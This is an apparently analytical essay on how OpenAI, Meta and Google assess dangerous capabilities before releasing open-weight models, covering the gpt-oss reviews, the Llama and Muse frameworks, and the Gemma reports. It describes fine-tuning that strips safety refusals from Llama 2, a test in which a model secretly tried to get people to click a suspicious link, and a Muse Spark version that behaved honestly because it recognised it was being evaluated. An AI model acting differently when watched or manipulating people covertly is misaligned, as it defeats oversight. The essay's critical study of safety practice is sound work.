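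OpenAI also restricted what the reviewers could recommend. A suggestion had to improve elicitation or add tests, concern catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of these rules also allowed suggestions about safeguards, and METR made one that OpenAI did not adopt. Fourteen business days is long enough to rerun a benchmark or add training data, but not to recruit novices and watch them work in a laboratory, which would have been the most direct test of the biology threshold. A company with a launch date has to stop taking suggestions at some point, but OpenAI set the date itself and could not take the weights back if a slower test later showed greater risk.

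METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or the merits of publishing the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the attacker in the study. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then releases the new weights. This seems a plausible way for a dangerous open model to appear, since the person who misuses it would need none of the start-up's money or expertise.

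### Reviewing a method and testing a model

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes an independent evaluation, in which an outside team applies its own tests to the model, from a methodology review, in which the team reads the developer's methods and evidence and recommends improvements. As far as OpenAI reports, METR and Kang only reviewed the methodology, while SecureBio also tested the model.

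OpenAI chose a review because repeating its experiments would have taken infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. Outsiders who tried would probably not have found the worst case. That is a good reason for OpenAI to do the training itself, but testing the finished copy takes far less infrastructure and expertise. SecureBio tested a copy OpenAI had trained for harm, and OpenAI could have offered METR or Kang a similar arrangement. OpenAI reports no outside test of the version it trained for hacking, although hacking is close to Kang's speciality. Kang also co-wrote one of the studies that Wallace and colleagues cite as evidence that better software around a model can raise its hacking scores.

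Reviewers can find flaws in a method by reading it, but they have to run tests to discover that a reported score is wrong. OpenAI nevertheless describes the reviewers' task as "confirmation of the claims", a stronger description than METR's. METR did not say whether it agreed that gpt-oss was below High.

Greenblatt noticed this gap when the model came out. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, he called OpenAI's choice of experts reasonable and guessed that they were mostly happy with the quality of the tests once OpenAI had made its changes. But he could not tell what they thought of OpenAI's overall interpretation, and he wanted future reviewers to give an opinion on that as well. (He was not at METR then, but METR now lists him among its staff.)

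### How much of the advice OpenAI took

OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers. It acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. METR made 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent, and counts the results like this:

| Type of recommendation from METR | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
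| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

That comes to 8, although METR writes that OpenAI had indicated 9. The difference probably comes from an urgent request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as implemented. METR considers it only partly addressed and leaves it out of the count.

The two sets of totals also don't quite match. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made five. But if METR marked 6 of the 12 urgent ones, SecureBio and Kang must have marked six, one more than they made. The figures work if all five of theirs were urgent and OpenAI counted one of METR's other recommendations as urgent. OpenAI would then have adopted two of the five from SecureBio and Kang and refused three, a lower rate than "9 of 12" suggests. METR's account supports this, since METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six requests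 that METR marked urgent.

Several of the changes improved the study. METR wanted the training data to resemble ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols, and OpenAI added a set of protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. ProtocolQA had faults that inflated models' scores, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability, updated an old virology test, and checked its training settings with its own specialists. METR had asked for plots of how scores rise with more computing at test time, and Wallace and colleagues included one for a single biology test and others for the hacking challenges.

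The most valuable addition was TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols that do not appear online. OpenAI presents it as a response to the review, though work on it may have started earlier, because scientists had to write up more than 100 protocols for it. gpt-oss clearly beat the rival open models on this test. That result is some of the best evidence against OpenAI's marginal-risk argument, and OpenAI may have published it because of the review. The extra training data mattered less, because the biology training as a whole raised the ProtocolQA score only slightly.

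### What OpenAI refused

OpenAI published its reasons for refusing the three urgent recommendations. One of these recommendations was to use best-of-N scaffolding, in which the model produces several answers or next steps and the best is picked, on every test. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this in part and expected little benefit from doing it everywhere. Its cybersecurity results support that expectation, since the method helped only slightly. In biology, however, Wallace and colleagues report using only a related technique, taking the most common of many answers, on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. They report nothing similar for the two protocol tests, where the model fell short of the experts and a few extra points would have been most informative.

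Another recommendation concerned attackers who might get most of their help from a stronger closed model and turn to an open one when the closed model refuses. A reviewer apparently wanted OpenAI to estimate the two models' combined score. OpenAI answered that closed models hardly ever refuse its test questions, apart from one set, so an open model would have few gaps to fill. That is true of the tests, but only because most of them are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Closed models refuse more often when the request is openly harmful, and OpenAI conceded that its tests would be a poor measure of how well an open model could fill those gaps.

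OpenAI also refused to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria for High capability. According to METR, OpenAI gave the reviewers its reasons for every recommendation it rejected, but the model card does not include the reasons for rejecting the eight less urgent ones.

### Which experts a model has to beat

None of the biology tests directly measures how much a model helps novices, so OpenAI compared the models' scores with those of human specialists. It used different kinds of specialist score for different tests:

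| Test | Human yardstick | Did the trained gpt-oss reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | about 20%, an approximate expert score | yes |
| Tacit knowledge | 63%, the 80th-percentile expert | yes |
| Tacit knowledge | 80%, the experts' consensus | no |
| ProtocolQA | 42%, the median expert | no |
| ProtocolQA | 54%, which OpenAI defines in two ways | no |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4%, the 80th-percentile expert | no |

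The 80th-percentile expert scored higher than about four in five of the experts who took the test. A consensus score is the score one person would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question. Since people tend to make different mistakes, a group usually scores higher this way than most of its members do alone.

On tacit knowledge, every model that OpenAI tested beat 63%, which was enough to outscore most of the individual experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI gives both figures in the model card, but Wallace and colleagues give only the consensus score in the paper. Someone who read only the paper would conclude that the models fell short of the experts.

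The lower figure seems the better comparison for this threshold. A novice who could ask one good specialist would already have meaningful help, and few could ask a whole panel. The consensus still gives a rough idea of the highest possible score, since some questions may be ambiguous.

The importance of ProtocolQA also depends on which expert mark is used. METR made several recommendations about that test because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If a model had to beat the experts on all four to count as High, ProtocolQA alone was keeping o3 below the threshold. But o3 beat the experts on the other three only if the 63% mark is used for the tacit knowledge test. Wallace and colleagues give o3 a score of 76.9% on that test, which is below the consensus mark, so by that mark o3 had failed two tests.

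This is why the proposal to drop ProtocolQA was so important. The reviewer who proposed it argued that the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. Without ProtocolQA, and before OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, the models would have beaten at least one human baseline on every remaining biology test. OpenAI kept ProtocolQA because it measured something the other tests did not. That reason was sound, since a novice probably needs the most help working out why an experiment has failed. It was also convenient for OpenAI, because ProtocolQA was the test its models failed. The result now depends less on one imperfect benchmark, because gpt-oss and o3 also scored below the expert baseline on TroubleshootingBench.

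OpenAI gives conflicting descriptions of the 54% figure. The model card attributes it to the experts' consensus, while the paper attributes it to the 80th-percentile expert. Both could be correct if the two values happen to be equal, but a mistake in one of the documents is more likely. The discrepancy is awkward because OpenAI says it adopted a recommendation to make its expert baselines clearer.

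The discrepancy makes no difference to gpt-oss, which scored 28.2% after all its training, about 14 points below even the median of the 19 scientists who took the test. It could matter for o3, because OpenAI's argument about gpt-oss relies partly on o3 being below High. At 39.2%, o3 was about three questions out of 108 short of the median expert, but about 16 short of the 54% mark. On TroubleshootingBench, o3 missed the expert mark by roughly two questions out of 52. Only 12 scientists took that test, so the mark depends heavily on how two or three of them did.

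### Thresholds that OpenAI did not publish

METR asked OpenAI to state which expert scores a model would have to beat to count as High, and why. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them.

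There is a good case for letting staff use some judgement in interpreting test results. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff treat the results as indications and weigh them against other evidence, including how reliable the tests were. For example, with a rigid rule, the inflated scores from the faulty version of ProtocolQA would have counted as real ability.

If a company never publishes its criteria, it can explain away an unwelcome score, and no outsider can show that it broke its own rule. Including "available safeguards" is also odd for an open-weight model, since most safeguards no longer apply after download.

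Preregistration is meant to prevent this by fixing the pass mark before the company sees the results. OpenAI has not explained how preregistered thresholds fit with a holistic decision. It might treat a model that crosses them as High unless there is a strong reason not to, or it might treat them as one consideration among many. The first approach would constrain the company much more. In either case, an internal record of the thresholds may constrain OpenAI's own staff, but outsiders have only the company's word that the record exists and that the verdict followed it.

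METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It recognises that this is difficult when a developer adds new tests, so it suggests that developers instead share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. TroubleshootingBench was a new test. OpenAI published the test's 36.4% mark but did not say whether it chose the mark before or after seeing the models' scores.

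Confidentiality does not fully explain why OpenAI kept the thresholds from METR. The reviewers had signed nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI had already shown them unpublished details of the data it used to make a model more dangerous. It could have shown them the thresholds on the same terms. OpenAI had asked METR to consider only whether the criteria were clear and whether the evidence behind them came from proper elicitation, not whether the criteria were right.

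### OpenAI's approval of METR's account

Under its nondisclosure agreement, METR had to send its account to OpenAI for review and approval before publishing it. OpenAI asked for one material change. In discussing its request for clear criteria, METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, which it removed because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote and said that its conclusions and takeaways had not changed.

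The published text still includes METR's complaint that the criteria for High were unclear and its observation that OpenAI would not share the thresholds. But the missing passage concerned the most disputed part of the review. Outsiders cannot tell whether the draft set out the criteria more clearly than the paper, or differently, or whether the change was trivial.

### Who paid the reviewers

METR's assurance is more credible because OpenAI did not pay for it. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its funding comes from donations, and its donors include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, but says that some decline and that no payment depends on the results.

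METR does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models, though, and OpenAI counts free or subsidised access as compensation. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, named this access as one of the organisation's conflicting incentives. She also mentioned donations from individual employees of AI companies, though METR no longer accepts them from staff at frontier developers. The access may be the stronger incentive, because METR could find another donor more easily than it could find another way to test an unreleased model.

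SecureBio has closer financial ties to AI developers. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that its AI team licensed tests to several leading developers and carried out evaluation projects with them, alongside its grants and government contracts. Under its current policy, SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments, takes no money for others, and discloses in its public reports which ones were paid for. It has since accepted a grant from the OpenAI Foundation for detecting disease outbreaks, which it keeps separate from its model evaluations. OpenAI does not name the assessors who decline payment, so its account does not show whether it paid SecureBio or Kang for their work on gpt-oss.

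## Meta's Frontier AI Framework and its assessments of Llama

Meta was already publishing the weights of its Llama models two years before OpenAI released gpt-oss. It adopted its first policy on when a model would be too dangerous to release in February 2025, published Llama 4 two months later, and rewrote the policy in April 2026. Despite having a long policy, Meta published almost no results on Llama 4's dangers, whereas OpenAI based its case for gpt-oss on a detailed study of one model.

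### Llama 2 and Llama 3.1

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, its researchers reported that more than 350 people had tried to get harmful answers from the model. The researchers also tested whether it could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They described the findings of these tests as marginal and mitigated, and gave no scores.

About three months later, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed how easily someone with the weights could undo such mitigation. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, they describe fine-tuning the largest chat version on a single GPU for less than $200. Afterwards it refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two sets of test questions, and it kept its general ability. Because the refusals could be removed so easily, the case for releasing the model had to rest on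 its lack of dangerous abilities. The result does not prove that Llama 2 was dangerous, since a model that answers every question about pathogens may still know too little to help someone cause harm.

Meta tested ability more seriously for Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published with the model in July 2024, describes two uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model.

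In the study of chemical and biological weapons, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, from obtaining an agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams could use the internet, and the others also had Llama 3, with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans. Meta found no significant uplift overall or for either type of weapon, and concluded that releasing the model carried low risk.

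To assess Llama 3's cybersecurity risk, Meta recruited 62 of its own employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each person attempted one hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3. Neither group did significantly better with Llama 3.

These studies were more direct than the written tests OpenAI later used for gpt-oss, because they measured what people achieved with the model. However, Meta did not publish the number of participants in the weapons study, their scores or the margin of error. "No significant uplift" could therefore mean that the model hardly helped, or that it helped by an amount too small for the study to detect.

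The hacking study measured 31 novices twice. With that sample, a standard statistical test has about an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of half a standard deviation (a measure of how much the change varies from person to person), and it would often miss a smaller one. All the novices used the model the second time, so practice could have exaggerated its effect or tiredness could have hidden it. Meta reported no trial in either field with a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned to assist attacks.

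### From an imagined disaster to a release decision

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) identifies disasters to prevent, then works backwards to the abilities a model would need to cause them. It covers three outcomes in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons. They include the automated takeover of a well-protected company network and the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Each outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already bring it about on that scale or at that cost with existing tools.

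For each catastrophic outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, sometimes with help from outside experts. A scenario describes how a certain kind of attacker might use a model to complete an essential step toward that outcome. In one, a small group with little training learns to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently. Meta then listed abilities the model would need, such as reproducing a complete protocol or interpreting scientific images.

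Testing starts on an early version of the model. If the model clearly lacks the listed abilities, training continues and staff keep watching its progress. If it has them, Meta tests it in more depth, possibly with another uplift study, and assigns one of three risk levels:

- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant uplift towards any threat scenario. Meta can release it.
- **High:** the model gives significant uplift but does not enable anyone to complete a scenario. Meta does not release it unless mitigations bring the risk down to moderate.
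- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned release. Meta stops development.

It makes sense to look for missing abilities first, because if a scenario is essential to a disaster and the model cannot help anyone complete it, Meta does not have to work out every later step. But the method depends on testers drawing out the model's full ability. Meta said it would account for tools and software that an attacker might add, and would consider how someone might enhance the model. It did not specifically commit to fine-tuning a copy to cause harm, which OpenAI later did with gpt-oss.

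Meta also set no scores for the three levels and no fixed list of tests. It argued that the science of evaluation was too immature for definitive numbers, so experts would have to weigh the evidence. That was fair in early 2025, but without set scores or tests, Meta could decide what counted as "significant" after seeing the results.

### How hard the "uniquely" test is to fail

Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". A model reached the critical level only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. This condition is very demanding, because even a highly dangerous model would not meet it if an attacker could do the same thing with a rival's model.

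The scenarios are also demanding. In one, a model must automate an entire attack on a fully patched network, either quickly or for much less than the service costs on the black market. In another, it must find and exploit flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find. A model that made a skilled criminal twice as fast would not complete either task on its own.

The uniqueness test mattered less for release than this suggests, because Meta already barred the release of models at the high level. In most cases, the release decision would have depended on whether the uplift was significant. But measuring uplift also included a similar comparison with existing models, and so the marginal-risk argument, because Meta defined an uplift study as one whose control group has existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models".

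Suppose a rival open-weight model already enabled amateurs to complete a weapons scenario, and Meta's new model did so equally well. The scenario could occur without Meta's model, so the model would not count as critical. It would not count as high either, because that level covers only models that do not enable any scenario. If the control group in an uplift study had the rival model, both groups would perform equally well, and Meta's model would count as moderate. Meta's leaders could be stricter than the wording required.

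Meta also gave itself a way to lower a model's risk rating from critical to high. If a model completed a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between the scenario and the disaster. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and assess the model again.

There is some logic to this, since a person who can grow a pathogen may still be unable to spread it. The model would also still be barred from release at that point, so the immediate effect would be to let development continue. But a company that adds scenarios once a model has failed is changing the test after seeing the result, which preregistration is meant to prevent.

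### Who decided and what outsiders could check

Under the 2025 framework, the research and product teams, joined by reviewers from other disciplines "as needed", reviewed the risk that remained after mitigation. A leadership team then either approved the model, asked for more tests or demanded more safeguards. Senior staff also approved the final judgement on uplift. Meta did not name the people or offices responsible, and it gave no safety team a veto. It could involve outside experts where it thought this appropriate, but did not have to show any outsider the results before release.

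Decision-makers were also to weigh the benefits of any model below the critical level. Meta admitted that benefits are hard to measure and partly a matter of judgement, so the company's own interest in release could affect how it weighs them.

Meta said it planned to keep publishing model cards and research papers, but it did not promise to disclose a model's risk level, its scores or the reasons for releasing it. It withheld the details of its scenarios, partly for security reasons. Meta also argued that open weights let the wider community assess a model independently. Outsiders can test a Llama model in ways that they cannot test a closed one, but only after its release.

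### What Meta disclosed about Llama 4

Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Meta says in the model card that it used expert-designed tests to find out whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, but the card does not give the result.

The cybersecurity part is slightly more detailed. Meta describes testing whether Llama 4 and similar models could automate attacks, find and exploit software flaws, and automate other harmful work. It concludes that the Llama 4 models do not introduce risks that could plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. It gives no supporting scores and does not state which of the framework's three levels it assigned.

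Meta did not report fine-tuning Llama 4 to test for harmful capabilities either. It may have run unpublished tests, but readers cannot give it credit for evidence they have not seen. They know less about Llama 4's dangers than about Llama 3.1's, although Meta adopted a formal policy, the Frontier AI Framework, between the two releases.

The framework may not have applied to Llama 4. Meta writes in the introduction that the framework covers models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, but in the definitions it includes only models that exceed them. Under the narrower definition, a developer slightly behind its competitors could keep releasing models without ever triggering its own policy. However, Meta's language about catastrophic outcomes in the Llama 4 model card suggests that it followed at least part of the process.

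### The Llama 4 leaderboard episode

Llama 4 became better known for a dispute over its score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. At the launch, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but many people assumed they could download the model with the high score.

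LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version of Maverick was customised to appeal to human voters. It then added the released version to its leaderboard, where it came 32nd. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with many custom variants and that this one also happened to do well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained its models on benchmark questions. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores.

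This episode shows that Meta was willing to advertise a released model with a score from another version, and that a reader can easily miss the difference. Because the claims were about performance rather than risk, it is not evidence that Meta misreported a weapons or hacking test.

A developer that wants to publish a model hopes for a low score on tests for dangerous abilities. Outsiders could expose the LMArena discrepancy because they could run the released model on the same site, but they have no comparable way to check Meta's private tests of Llama 4 for dangerous abilities.

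### Outside gradings and the 2026 revision

In July 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave Meta 22% for its risk management. Anthropic had the highest score, at 35%, and SaferAI rated every company it examined as weak. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours stricter control of AI, gave Meta a D in its AI Safety Index. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. These grades rely heavily on what companies publish, so a firm that tests well in private would still score badly. Marking Meta down for missing evidence seems reasonable in the case of Llama 4.

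Meta replaced the policy in April 2026. In Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". The new policy, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers loss of human control over AI as well as the two original areas of risk. It also changes what each level means:

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
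|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift: release | Could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario: deploy |
| High | Significant uplift, but no complete scenario: do not release | Could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one: develop with mitigations |

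The change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" loosens the wording more than the practice, because the old policy also let Meta release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. The change in the standard matters more. A model now contributes substantially if it is "a material factor" in an outcome, which is much easier to establish than the old requirement that the outcome would not occur without the model.

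Meta also partly fixed how it compares its models with existing tools. An outcome now counts as net new if people could not achieve it without general-purpose AI, so the policy no longer excludes an outcome just because a rival's model makes it possible. But Meta did not change its definition of an uplift study, which lets the control group use existing AI models. An uplift study could still make a dangerous model look harmless if an equally dangerous one was already available.

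The new policy also includes some numbers. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until it has completed harder tests. Meta confirms the high rating if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms. Outsiders could hold Meta to a rule like this if it published the scores.

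For open-weight models, the most important addition is fine-tuning. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it now commits to training the model in dangerous subjects to estimate the upper limit of its ability. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss. Meta also says that when it tests such a model's safeguards, it will assume attackers can train the model further.

Taken literally, that assumption should rule out publishing the weights of almost any model that Meta rates high, because the safeguards would have to survive hostile fine-tuning, and the defences that Casper and colleagues surveyed did not hold for long. Yet Meta's example of an acceptable safeguard relies on refusals. Meta would accept a model that refuses or answers safely on BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals in biology, at least 80% of the time in ordinary use and 40% of the time under typical attacks. Those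 figures may have some meaning for a closed model with filters, but they give little assurance about a model whose refusals someone can train away. Meta does not set a separate figure for open weights.

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk now assign the risk level before mitigation. Either can decide whether to approve the model, but deployment also needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. This is clearer than leaving decisions to an unnamed leadership team, but the decisions are not independent, because the director works under the Chief AI Officer, who also has a stake in Meta's models doing well. In *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reports that the AI chief promoted a new release as catching up with those two competitors.

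Meta also promised to publish a preparedness report for each advanced model. The report should include test results, the effort spent on elicitation, the access that outside evaluators had and the reasons for release. If Meta removes information, it should explain why as far as it safely can. Such a report would have filled most of the gaps in the Llama 4 model card. But Meta promises to publish it "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which does not have to be before release.

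### Muse Spark and the return to open weights

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first major model under the new policy, in April 2026 without open weights. Fortune described it as primarily an in-house tool, unlike the Llama models. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable for use within its Meta AI assistant. In July, Meta rated the risk of an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, as moderate or lower after mitigation.

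Those verdicts applied to a model on Meta's own servers, where filters and monitoring still worked. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found that a version close to the launched one recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had observed before. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use.

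Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. The same month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a broader case for spreading powerful AI widely in *The Future is for Everyone*. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and warns against concentrating AI in a few institutions. On this view, withholding a model has dangers of its own. The argument is serious, but it also gives the people judging Meta's test results another reason to favour release.

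On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end desktop computers, where Meta cannot monitor it. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the model is an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, released with software support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because of the open release. Meta tested the model under its policy, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and found that it met the thresholds for release. The announcement does not make clear whether the model would have met them if it did not refuse harmful requests. If it would not have, Meta's finding depends on a safeguard that downloaders can remove.

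Meta pointed readers to the model card for detailed results and said that the full evaluation report would be "available soon". It put the weights online before publishing its full evidence that they were safe to release. Under the April policy, Meta was supposed to update its risk report promptly when a closed model became open. A short delay might satisfy that wording, but a delay matters more for open weights because Meta cannot take them back.

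When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it already had a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, which it had launched on 2 September. Constantin reports that Meta would not say whether it planned to publish that model's weights as well.

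## Google's assessments of Gemma

Google has published the weights of four main generations of Gemma since early 2024. The Gemma models are related to Google's closed Gemini models but smaller. The largest has 31 billion parameters, far fewer than Meta's Muse Spark Open. Google justifies releasing them largely by their limited ability. It argues that a weaker model needs less testing, and that thorough tests of a stronger model usually cover the weaker one too.

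### What Google measured and what it only asserted

| Generation | Largest model (parameters) | Weapons knowledge | Hacking | Answers that break Google's content rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, early 2024 | 7 billion | no result | no result | safer than a rival's in 63.5% of comparisons |
| Gemma 2, mid-2024 | 27 billion | "low", no score | scores on three sets of challenges | fewer than before, no rate |
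| Gemma 3, March 2025 | 27 billion | "low", no score | no result | "low", no rate |
| Gemma 4, April 2026 | 31 billion | no result | no result | "minimal", no rate |

In *Gemma*, Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues (2024) report that people compared the first-generation model's answers with those of Mistral 7B, a rival open-weight model, on about 400 prompts about basic safety. Gemma's win rate was 63.5%, counting each tie as half a win. The team also ran standard tests for bias and toxic language, and Google staff tried to provoke harmful answers. The assessment did not cover weapons or hacking, which is easy to defend for such a small model in early 2024.

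Google published far more about Gemma 2. Riviere, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma 2*, tested the 27-billion-parameter model on hacking, on finding flaws in code, and on self-proliferation, which means copying itself to other computers and getting the resources to keep running. They set its scores beside those of two closed Gemini models:

| Test | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
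|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF hacking challenges solved, out of 76 | 28 | 62 | 34 |
| Google's own hacking challenges solved, out of 13 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Harder hacking challenges solved, out of 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-proliferation tasks completed, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps completed within those tasks, out of 45 | 16 | 25 | 22 |
| SecretPatch, a test of spotting code flaws | 74% | 67% | 72% |

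Google also tested persuasion on human volunteers. When the model had a secret instruction to get people to click a suspicious link, 34% clicked it, about the same as with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google gives the numbers for these results, so readers can dispute its interpretation. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the team used multiple-choice questions and called the model's knowledge "low", but readers can't assess that judgment because the team gave no score, pass mark or expert baseline.

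Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) omits the hacking, self-proliferation and persuasion results included in earlier reporting. Google DeepMind kept the weapons questions because the new models were better at science and mathematics, and again reported only that the models knew little about weapons.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes no results from weapons or hacking tests. The company writes that Gemma 4 goes through "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". It may have tested for dangerous abilities and kept the results private, or it may mean only the tests of whether a model follows content rules, which cover material such as hate speech, sexual content and dangerous instructions. A low violation rate on those tests shows only that a model usually refuses requests for such material.

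Google also published the technical report late, in July. The model had come out on 2 April, according to AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an outside grading of Google's summary of the training data.

### Testing in proportion to capability

Mesnard and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Google would match its assessments and safeguards to the potential risk of each model. They added that, as capabilities advanced, the company might test for longer, release in stages or find other ways to give access. This is sensible up to a point, because specialists who can test for weapons risks are scarce, and their time is better spent on a frontier model than on one that runs on a phone.

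Google published less evidence as its models improved, contrary to the principle. On the GPQA science questions, the largest model scored 34.3% in Gemma 2, 42.4% in Gemma 3 and 84.3% in Gemma 4. Google said it tested weapons knowledge because of the improvement in science between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The improvement from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was about five times as large on GPQA, but Google published no weapons result for Gemma 4. Part of the GPQA gain comes from letting Gemma 4 reason before it answers, a feature an attacker can also use.

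The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much testing a model needs. According to Google DeepMind, the smallest Gemma 4 model performs roughly as well as the largest Gemma 3 model, though it has only a tenth as many parameters.

Google also used a marginal-risk argument. In its reports on the first three generations of Gemma, it predicted that the release would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger and more powerful models were already available. That was plausible for the first Gemma. The Gemma 4 report doesn't include the claim, which would be harder to defend for that model. On the LMArena leaderboard, the 31-billion-parameter version scored 1451 in June 2026, against 1456 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. LMArena measures people's preferences, not dangerous capabilities, so the two models could still differ greatly in biology or hacking.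 But a compressed copy of the Gemma model is about 19 GB and fits on a single good graphics card, while DeepSeek's model needs far more hardware. As with gpt-oss, that ease of use adds some risk.

### Does a test of Gemini cover Gemma?

Google DeepMind justified running fewer tests on Gemma 3 by saying that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ...". It did not name the more capable model or cite a result for it.

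The reasoning works if Gemma is weaker than the tested model at the dangerous task, the tested model is below the danger threshold, and nobody can retrain Gemma to match the tested model.

Gemma 3 probably met the first condition. Its largest version scored below Gemini 2.0 Pro on all ten general benchmarks that Google used to compare them, including by 22 points on GPQA. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at a particular task. Gemma 2 beat Gemini 1.0 Ultra on the InterCode challenges and the self-proliferation steps, and it beat the much stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro at spotting code flaws on SecretPatch. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are still a reason to run at least a small test in each dangerous area, as Google did for Gemma 2.

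The second condition has become the difficult one. If a stronger model is clearly safe, a weaker one should be too, but if the stronger model may be dangerous, the weaker one could be either safe or dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Google could no longer rule out that new models would help with biological weapons. From then on, Google needed evidence about Gemma itself.

Retraining threatens the third condition, though perhaps less than it seems. OpenAI's extra biology training raised gpt-oss's scores only slightly, so a model that trails by 20 points is unlikely to catch up that way. Removing refusals made a much bigger difference, so the comparison is fair only if Google tested Gemini with its refusals removed, and the Gemma reports do not cover that. The argument also requires the gap to stay wide, which means a developer whose open models are close to its best closed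 one can't rely on it for long.

### Whether Google's safety framework applies

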